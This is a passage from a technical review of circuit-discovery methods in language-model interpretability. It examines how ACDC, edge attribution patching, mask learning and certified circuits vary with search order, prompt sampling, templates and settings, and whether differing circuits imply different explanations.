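| Primary only | 2 | 1 |
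| Both | 0 | 3 |

Ablating the primary head alone causes a loss of 1, a third of what the head contributes in the intact model. The losses from the two single ablations also add up to 1, but removing both heads together causes a loss of 3.

Suppose an analyst prunes whole heads and deletes any whose removal lowers performance by less than 1.5. If the analyst tests the primary head first, it is deleted, and the backup stays because removing it would now lower performance by 2. If the analyst tests the backup first, it is deleted and the primary stays. With an OR gate, keeping either input preserves half of the mechanism, but here testing the primary first leaves a circuit that the intact model does not use.

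ACDC has some protection against this. A backup that reacts to the primary head must come later in the computation, so ACDC, which works back from the output, tests the backup first. ACDC also deletes edges rather than whole heads, so cutting the primary head's edge to the output leaves its edge to the backup in place, and the backup may stay inactive. Neither safeguard helps with an OR gate between two heads in the same layer.

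An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that removing edges one at a time can make all of them seem unimportant, even when removing two together does serious damage. They took three edges that form a path through GPT-2 Small: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. They removed these edges from the otherwise intact model and measured how often it still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on the IOI task. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

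Backup heads may not explain this result. In a simple chain, cutting one link would stop the signal, so cutting another would change little. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so the damaged model was biased towards the wrong one. O'Neill and Bui, following Wang and colleagues, list the head on this path among those that make the right name less likely.

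### Rerunning ACDC with shuffled heads

Chen and colleagues also tested ACDC's order dependence directly. They ran it repeatedly on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small with a fixed threshold of 0.00398. They kept the order of the layers and varied only the order of the heads within each layer, which is arbitrary.

| Replacement value | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average accuracy |
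|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activations | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

With corrupted activations, half of an average circuit (174 edges) appeared in every run, and the other half depended on the order of the heads. Two average-sized circuits sharing only those 174 edges would have a Jaccard index of 0.33, so typical runs overlapped at least that much, compared with about 0.005 for random circuits of this size. With zero ablation, only 14% of an average circuit appeared in every run. The table omits the number of orders, which affects both edge counts because each extra run can only shrink the set of edges found in every run and enlarge the set found in at least one.

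Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that the task has no unique circuit. The figures only roughly match the example of interchangeable pairs. With corrupted activations, 434 edges appeared in some runs but not in others. If they all came in interchangeable pairs, an average circuit would contain half of them, but it contained 41%. Larger groups of substitutes would explain the difference, but so would many small effects near the threshold. In the example of the ten equal edges, such effects make the circuit depend on the order even though no edge is a substitute for another. The experiment therefore shows that ACDC's output depends on an arbitrary order, but not how much of this dependence comes from redundancy in the model.

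It covers one task in one small model at one threshold. Repeating it elsewhere would mostly require computing time. Conmy and colleagues report that a run on a coarse version of the GPT-2 Small graph took eight minutes on one GPU, while some runs on a finer version took several hours. A replication would also have to state its order explicitly, because Chen and colleagues describe increasing head number as ACDC's default, while Conmy and colleagues give decreasing order as their general rule.

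### Scoring every edge on the intact model

Edge attribution patching (EAP) has no visiting order. It scores an edge from u to v as

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG, the variant based on integrated gradients. Both methods compute all the scores before removing anything, so renumbering the heads can matter only when scores tie. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, ran both with five random seeds on small transformers whose circuits are known by construction, and found negligible differences between seeds.

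However, these methods ignore interactions between edges. Tan and colleagues define the interaction of two edges as the effect of changing both minus the sum of their separate effects. For small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the input of the same component, they show that the interaction is approximately Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task metric. Scoring each edge separately omits this term. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also notes that EAP can miss critical interactions.

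In the OR gate, the whole effect comes from the interaction between the two inputs, so removing either one alone changes nothing. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU is flat and each input has a gradient of zero. An older gradient-based method that Conmy and colleagues tried on their toy model found neither input. That result treats the inputs alike, but a circuit missing both cannot perform the task. Testing pairs of edges would catch such cases, but the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small form about 528 million pairs.

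One comparison suggests that one-shot scoring (EAP-IG) can be much less accurate than sequential pruning (ACDC). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%.

Missing interactions may not explain all of such a gap, because gradients only approximate the effect of patching an edge. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from exact patching effects, but they measured these one edge at a time, so the scores ignore interactions too. On IOI, circuits based on exact effects soon recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. The approximation therefore caused much of the loss on that task. On a task about naming categories, however, exact effects never produced a circuit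 as faithful as the best one from EAP-IG.

### Growing a circuit back from the output

After scoring every edge, an analyst still has to choose which ones to keep. The n highest-scoring edges may not connect to one another, and an edge with no route to the output contributes nothing. When Hanna and colleagues pruned the disconnected parts of EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits for a subject-verb agreement task, no edges were left.

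They therefore build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they consider every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit and add the one with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from. They stop after n edges. This gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges.

The scores stay fixed during this procedure, but the algorithm can choose an edge only after reaching the node that edge leads to. Suppose an input connects to A with a score of 0.3 and to B with 0.9, while A connects to the output with 0.5 and B with 0.2. The circuit is allowed two edges.

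| Selection rule | Edges chosen | Complete path? |
|---|---|---|
| Two highest scores | input→B, A→output | No |
| Grow from the output | A→output, input→A | Yes |
| Grow from the input | input→B, input→A | No |
| Path with the highest total | input→B, B→output | Yes |

Growing the circuit from the output finds the path through A, which totals 0.8, instead of the path through B, which totals 1.1, because the strongest edge lies behind a weak one. Hanna and colleagues think that finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably intractable (NP-hard). They also note that the same procedure could start from the inputs, and in the example this changes the result. Their method therefore depends on the choice of direction instead of the order of the heads. Exact ties can matter more than in an ordinary ranking, because the edge that enters first determines which edges become available next.

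### Learning which edges to keep

Mask learning adjusts all the edges together. Each edge has a weight between 0, which gives it a replacement value, and 1, which gives it its normal value. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible to 0. At the end, the method rounds each weight to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduces Edge Pruning, and *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduces DiscoGP. An earlier method of this kind, subnetwork probing, learns weights for whole components.

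These methods have no visiting order, and they can take interactions into account because each edge's weight changes in the presence of the others. But a random seed sets the initial weights, and random noise during training decides which edges are on at each step. They also don't solve the OR gate problem. The penalty is lower for keeping one input than for keeping both, so even a perfect optimiser would keep only one, and chance would determine which. In Conmy and colleagues' toy model, subnetwork probing found only one of the two inputs, along with several nodes that did not belong in the circuit.

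Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP 20 times on the IOI task with different random initialisations. The circuits had an average of 987 edges and an accuracy of 99.95%. Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. When they compared two runs on each of nine tasks, the Jaccard index was between 0.185 and 0.264.

These figures can't be directly compared with those from shuffled ACDC runs, because DiscoGP requires a circuit to work with everything outside it set to zero. This requirement probably also explains why *Sheaf Discovery* reports that ACDC's IOI circuits did about as well as random ones, while other studies find them fairly accurate. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary circuits typically fail when the rest of the model is set to zero, because corrupted activations retain much of the original information.

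The training objective also affects how much runs agree. The lowest Jaccard index between any two IOI circuits was 0.34 when Edge Pruning had to match the full model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, but 0.064 when it only had to predict the right name. Average accuracy was slightly higher in the second case, at 98.65% compared with 96.95%. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole vocabulary forces the method to keep edges that the task does not need. If so, the runs agree more because the requirement is stricter, not because the search is more reliable.

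## How much circuits change with the prompts and settings

Researchers usually want to know how a model performs a task in general, but they can only run it on a sample of prompts. A different sample changes every edge's score, which may change the circuit.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit search as a statistical estimator, much as a poll estimates opinion in a country. They study EAP and its variants, which select edges by their average score over n prompts:

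ŝₑ = (1/n) Σᵢ sₑ(xᵢ)

Here sₑ(xᵢ) is the score of edge e on prompt xᵢ. Estimator variance is the part of a result's variation that comes from finite samples or approximation, and more data or better methods could reduce it.

Edge scores vary widely between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 Small by ablating edges one at a time on the greater-than and IOI tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. This variation comes from the model itself, because an edge can matter more for some prompts than for others. EAP estimates the same effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of its scores often exceeded their mean.

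Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is c times the mean, the average over n independent prompts has a standard error of c/√n times the mean. With 100 prompts, that is 5% of the mean for c = 0.5 and 10% for c = 1. EAP would need 400 prompts to be as precise as exact effects are with 100. More prompts do not correct a consistent error in the gradient estimate for an edge, because the average then converges on the wrong value.

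Small errors in the scores can change which edges the selection rule keeps. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an edge's true average is 1.03. With 100 prompts, the edge falls below the threshold in about 28% of samples if c = 0.5 and 39% if c = 1. Or suppose the rule keeps the 20 highest-scoring edges. Ten edges score far above the rest, and 20 nearly tied edges compete for the other ten places. If the selection among the tied edges is effectively random, the circuits from two samples share about 15 of the 25 edges that appear in either one, for a Jaccard index of 0.6.

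Greedy pruning on ten pairs of interchangeable edges also gave an overlap of 0.6. An overlap of 0.6 could therefore come from noise in the estimate or from redundancy in the model. Collecting more prompts would help distinguish the two, because it separates near-ties but leaves exact substitutes tied.

### One hundred resamples

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-1B is a 2024 model from Meta, about ten times as large as GPT-2 Small. The three tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose a verb to follow "The worker" or "The workers".

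They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and searched for a circuit using each one. Each resample is the same size as the original dataset and is drawn from it at random with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. In other runs, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
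|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

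The bootstrap average is well below 0.8, the minimum Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. They take the higher figures in the other columns as a sign that individual edges vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts.

The table is weak evidence for that interpretation. The paraphrase column leaves out the agreement task, and without that task the three averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The gap between the first two columns is also puzzling, because a bootstrap imitates drawing a new dataset of the same size from the same source, so the two should give similar overlaps.

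Llama's IOI circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference. The researchers had both an existing IOI dataset and a program that generates IOI prompts, so the two conditions may also have differed in the kind of prompt or the size of the dataset.

### Circuits of a few edges

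Many of the circuits in this study are very small. The search's target is 30 edges, raised only if no path connects the input to the output. Most of the circuits in the comparison of settings had fewer than 30. The Jaccard index is coarse for circuits this small. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges score 5/7, or 0.71, while two 200-edge circuits that share 199 edges score 0.99.

For GPT-2 Small on the agreement task, the search returned a circuit with a single edge under seven of the eight combinations of settings. Only the direct connection from the input to the output can form a complete path by itself, so the perfect overlap of 1.00 in the table probably means the search kept returning this edge.

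Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the settings. For Llama Instruct, they compared seven combinations of scoring method, replacement value and rule for aggregating scores, and measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On greater-than, EAP-IG with summed scores and mean ablation produced the median circuit, which had 28 edges. Switching to median scores and corrupted activations produced a 10-edge circuit that shared three edges with the median circuit, an overlap of 0.086. On IOI, a nine-edge circuit shared one edge with the six-edge median circuit, an overlap of 0.071.

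Overlap can also be low when the larger circuit contains all or nearly all of the smaller one. Replacing mean ablation with corrupted activations, but still summing the scores, gave a 16-edge circuit whose overlap with the 28-edge circuit was 0.571, which is possible only if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which further trains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger. Across three seeds on IOI, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93. Such figures would arise if one circuit were about 1.7 times the size of the other and contained nearly all of it.

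In the comparison of settings, all five settings that used corrupted activations gave IOI circuits that disagreed with the full Llama Instruct model on 69% of prompts, although the circuits ranged from 3 to 12 edges. On greater-than, the disagreement was 20% for all five. The most likely explanation is that circuits this small hardly affect the output, which depends instead on the corrupted activations in the rest of the model. If so, the low overlaps show that the search is unstable but reveal little about the model's mechanism.

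A larger experiment on GPT-2 Small suggests that the instability has limits. Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and settings together and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and the most common one in 91.5%. The Jaccard index counts all edges equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

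In the experiment with noisy prompts, the strength of the noise ranged from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2, so a single run at that strength would be a poor guide to the results of another. Not all of the change between strengths is estimator variance, because changing the strength also changes what is being measured.

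### Different templates, different circuits

A better scoring method can make circuits depend less on which prompts are sampled. Wu and colleagues compared EAP-IG with their conductance method, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from every pair of samples. They did this separately for each template, the fixed wording into which a program inserts names or nouns. The circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

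Wu and colleagues point out that a method could achieve perfect overlap by returning the same circuit every time, regardless of the task, and they checked that their circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG. Both methods used the same model and data, so the improvement in overlap shows that some of EAP-IG's instability comes from its scoring formula.

Circuits can depend on the prompt template. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts with various templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M.

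In one pair of prompts, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, but they shared only 164, a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong form. The prompt's own circuit gave a difference of 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit gave −0.22, so it favoured the wrong form. The second prompt's circuit transferred fairly well to the first prompt, with a difference of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model. A single pair can't show how often such reversals happen.

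Averaging over templates creates another problem if the templates use different edges. Suppose edge a matters only for template A, edge b only for template B, and edge c somewhat for both.

| Edge | Effect on A | Effect on B | Average, 50% A | Average, 70% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| b | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the prompts are split equally between the two templates, c ranks first overall, although it ranks first for neither template alone. When 70% of the prompts use template A, a ranks first. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would make either ranking more certain but would not show which proportions are right. This variation comes from real differences in how the model handles the templates and from the analyst's choice of which templates to include, so it is not estimator variance.

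Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by tracing what each attention head responds to in a single run of the model, without patching. Their IOI circuits clustered by prompt structure, and heads received different signals in different clusters. When they translated the task into other languages, the model reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often language-specific. Two prompts can therefore appear to share a mechanism when only the components are listed, even though a more detailed description would show differences.

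These results need not conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts with quite different grammar, while Méloux and colleagues derived their circuits from averages over whole datasets, which smooth out differences between prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since a task can have endless templates. To see whether training could force a model to use one circuit for all of them, they examined transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. One task was choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string in Python code. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between the circuits for different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34. The overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable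 amount, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for more purposes. Two ordinary models had a higher overlap between templates, about 0.37.

As an alternative, Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This definition would make "one circuit per task" true by definition, and researchers would still have to decide how much overlap makes two circuits the same.

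### A guarantee from random deletion

It is also possible to build stability into the search itself. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap an existing search in a voting procedure:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
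4. Include a component if its probability of selection is reliably above a threshold τ, exclude it if its probability of rejection is reliably above τ, and otherwise abstain. Components with an abstention stay out of the final circuit.

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose two datasets differ by one edit. With probability p, the random deletion removes the example that differs, and the remaining data are identical. One edit can therefore change a component's probability of selection by at most 1 − p, and r edits can change it by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ stays above one half as long as

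r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mostly use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. With these settings, one edit can lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, but two edits could lower it to 0.31. The guarantee therefore covers only one edit to a dataset of 50 images.

This argument shows that a certified component would still win a majority vote after the edit. Anani and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the component remains certified and the circuit does not change. A simple case contradicts it. Suppose a search selects a neuron unless a particular image is in the data. Without that image, the neuron is selected every time and becomes certified. After a single edit that adds the image, the neuron is selected only when the deletion removes the image, which happens 60% of the time. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure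 abstains and the neuron drops out of the circuit.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the replacement value, the scoring method or the model. It can take little computing time to obtain. For one image classifier, storing and reusing each image's scores cut the time for 1,000 runs to 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average overlap was 0.973, which they contrast with the instability that Méloux and colleagues reported. But the seeds changed only which examples each run deleted, not the original images, and with 1,000 deletions per run the selection frequencies barely move. The high overlap shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for stable results, but it isn't comparable with 0.561, which measures the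 effect of resampling the data. In a more relevant test, they found circuits again on different kinds of image, such as objects in unusual settings. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones in this test, although both varied widely on one of the four image sets.

For language tasks, the procedure deletes far more data. With 100 prompts and p = 0.99, it certifies some circuits against up to 59 edits, but a subsample contains only one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsamples contain none. If empty subsamples counted as votes against an edge, no edge could reach a threshold of 0.85 or more, so the certificate depends on how the procedure handles empty subsamples.

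### Stable circuits that explain little

A stability guarantee against 59 edits out of 100 still applies when most of the prompts are replaced with prompts for another task, although a task-specific circuit might be expected to change in that case. A search whose result did not depend on its data would be guaranteed stable under any number of edits. Stability is therefore evidence for a circuit only if the search would have returned something else for a different behaviour.

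Llama's agreement circuits are stable but inaccurate. Circuits from new datasets had an average overlap of 0.80, one of the higher figures for that model, but their predictions differed from the full model's on 77% of prompts.

The accuracy figures for certified circuits don't show that the circuits are faithful to the full model. On ImageNet, certified circuits classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 78% for the full model. On a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, the circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled everything a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. A faithful circuit should also reproduce the full model's mistakes. In the circuit for digital watches, the procedure dropped neurons that respond to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues regard as spurious.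 If the model uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without those neurons explains the model less completely, even though it is a cleaner watch detector.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows most clearly why circuits need to be compared between tasks. For five models and six tasks, Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by taking the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. They defined a task circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt, so largely the same components recurred across prompts.

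However, the circuits were mostly not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching, a related scoring method, found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

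Some of this overlap occurs because the components are large. The two smallest models have 234 components each, including 26 MLP blocks. A circuit with 10% of the components contains 23, and in the EAP-IG circuits nearly all of these were MLP blocks, so any two such circuits must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks.

When Li and Subramani used individual neurons instead, the task circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the circuit for a single prompt. Yet ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. The few neurons that recurred across prompts were much more informative about the task than the heads and MLP blocks that recurred almost every time.

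## Whether a different circuit means a different conclusion

Two circuits that share few edges can still support the same statement about a model, such as "it finds the earlier occurrence of this word and copies the word that followed". They can also support contradictory statements. The Jaccard index can't distinguish these cases because it measures only how many edges the circuits share, not what those edges do.

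### Noise, rival explanations and alternative routes

Suppose two runs on the same task return circuits that share a third of their edges. The difference may be noise, which more prompts or a better scoring method would reduce. It may instead reflect non-identifiability, where both circuits are equally valid but lead to incompatible explanations. For example, a neuron might signal "both inputs are on" under one explanation and "at least one input is on" under the other. Or the two circuits may perform the same computation through different edges. If a head's output can reach the last layer either directly or through an MLP that passes it along, each circuit may keep a different route, but the account of what the model computes stays the same.

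Whether alternative routes count as rival explanations depends on what an explanation is for. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide an explanation into an algorithm and its location in the network, and call two explanations incompatible if they differ in either. By this definition, two routes for the same computation are enough to make the explanation non-identifiable. That matters to someone who wants to edit or monitor the components responsible, but not to someone who only wants to know the algorithm.

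### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues looked for incompatible explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

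They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a candidate, they patched in its value from another input and checked whether the network's output matched the algorithm's after the same swap. They found 159 placements that matched for every pair of inputs, including some for each algorithm.

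Suppose a neuron's activation falls as more inputs are switched on, and the analyst must choose a threshold above which the activation counts as 1. The choice of threshold can lead to two different interpretations of the same neuron.

| Inputs that are on | Activation | Reading with threshold 0.7 | Reading with threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

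The neuron represents "neither input is on" with the higher threshold and "the inputs are not both on" with the lower one. An explanation of XOR can use either condition, provided that another neuron supplies the missing information.

This ambiguity occurs in a second XOR network, for which Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. But the counts overstate the variety, since the 24 readings use only six different sets of thresholds. Readings with the same thresholds give every neuron the same value on all four inputs, and differ only in what a gate would do with combinations that never occur. For example, one neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the layer below. It is an OR gate in some readings and a copy of "not both" in others, but the two labels always agree because "neither" is never true without "not both".

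Some of the remaining variety comes from requiring yes-or-no values. The neuron in the table tracks how many inputs are on. Describing it that way would cover both readings but would still leave dozens of circuits to choose from.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, because several were equally simple.

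XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit can easily get all of them right. A more demanding behaviour should rule out more explanations. Training one network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

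### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 Small

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. After finding one circuit for the IOI task, Chen and colleagues searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both scored 100% with the rest of the model set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Their edges were also concentrated in different layers.

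This shows that low-overlap alternatives exist, but not that the intact model uses both. Deleting the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or the model's other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

Other results from the same experiments point to a small shared core. Chen and colleagues repeatedly intersected their circuits, and the result still scored over 90% when only 11 edges were left. A circuit of just three of those edges scored 86.7%. When the search could not use these three, it found no circuit that scored above 80%.

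Chen and colleagues nonetheless reject the idea of an indispensable core, because they found good circuits without the three edges after splitting the prompts by whether the repeated name comes first or second. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes second, the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, so a circuit can succeed by using position alone. Their result shows that the core is unnecessary for each half of the task, but the whole task may require a different computation.

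*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a reported group of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A circuit can therefore be more identifiable on some prompts than on others, even within one model.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

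In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that variation between circuits can be harmless. Their main task requires the model to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again, so the model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

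The researchers made prompts from four bands of word frequency, plus a control condition that samples words roughly as often as they occur in the training data. They ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They compared the circuits' edges and tested each circuit on the other bands.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
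|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. An analyst who looked only at the edges might conclude that the models handle rare and common words differently.

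The last two columns report a test of that conclusion. The researchers started from a universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added edges from one band's circuit. These edges also helped on the other bands, where the average gain was 81% of the gain on the band's own prompts in the smallest model and 93–97% in the rest. If they did something specific to one band, they should have helped little on the others.

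It is less clear which edges this test added. The paper describes them as edges found in only one condition. But in every model, adding them closes the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit on a band's own prompts, while a separate breakdown attributes almost none of this gap to edges found in only one condition. These edges may be able to replace more widely shared ones. The test may instead have added every edge outside the universal core, in which case it shows that whole circuits work on other bands, but not that their most distinctive edges do.

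Whatever the answer to this question, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in the four models above 70 million parameters. Many of the remaining edges looked like noise, since 87–93% of those found in only one condition also appeared in only one of the three extractions.

The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands averaged 71.7% accuracy on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits scored 80% and 86%. Circuits from the rarer bands averaged 92.1% on the more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because circuits for rarer words had more edges and tended to contain those for common words. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but those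 for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for more common words transferred better.

They also tested the models without using circuits. They took the model's internal state at the last word of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the inserted state's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. But this result comes from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in most of the models. The model may already have found the target by then, so the test is better evidence of how the model reads out the answer than of how it finds it.

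### Could these tests have detected a real difference?

The tests might have found no difference because they could not detect one, so the researchers built a task that requires two mechanisms. A marker at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from earlier in the prompt, as before, or instead answer from a table it memorised in training.

They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised table, while ablating MLPs did the opposite. This confirmed, before any circuit search, that the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

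| Comparison of circuits | Jaccard index | Result on the other circuit's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different prompts | 0.789 | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Different rules | 0.211 | Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit |

The control shows that the tests can detect a difference between mechanisms. But copying from a prompt and recalling a memorised table are very different mechanisms, so the tests might still miss a subtler difference.

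### Testing components instead of edges

The level at which researchers evaluate a circuit can also hide differences. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit and gives every other edge its corrupted activation. Source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit.

Suppose a head has 50 outgoing edges and a circuit includes one of them. Source-level evaluation also keeps the other 49. If a second circuit includes a different edge from the same head but otherwise matches the first, source-level evaluation runs the same network for both. The two circuits therefore get identical scores, even if only one of them works when tested on its own edges.

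Source-level evaluation raised the universal core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. In the larger model, this made a core with about 12% accuracy on its own edges appear nearly complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level scores as the main measure. The equivalence they report between bands is more convincing because most of the evidence for it comes from edge-level tests.

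### Circuits that lead to different statements

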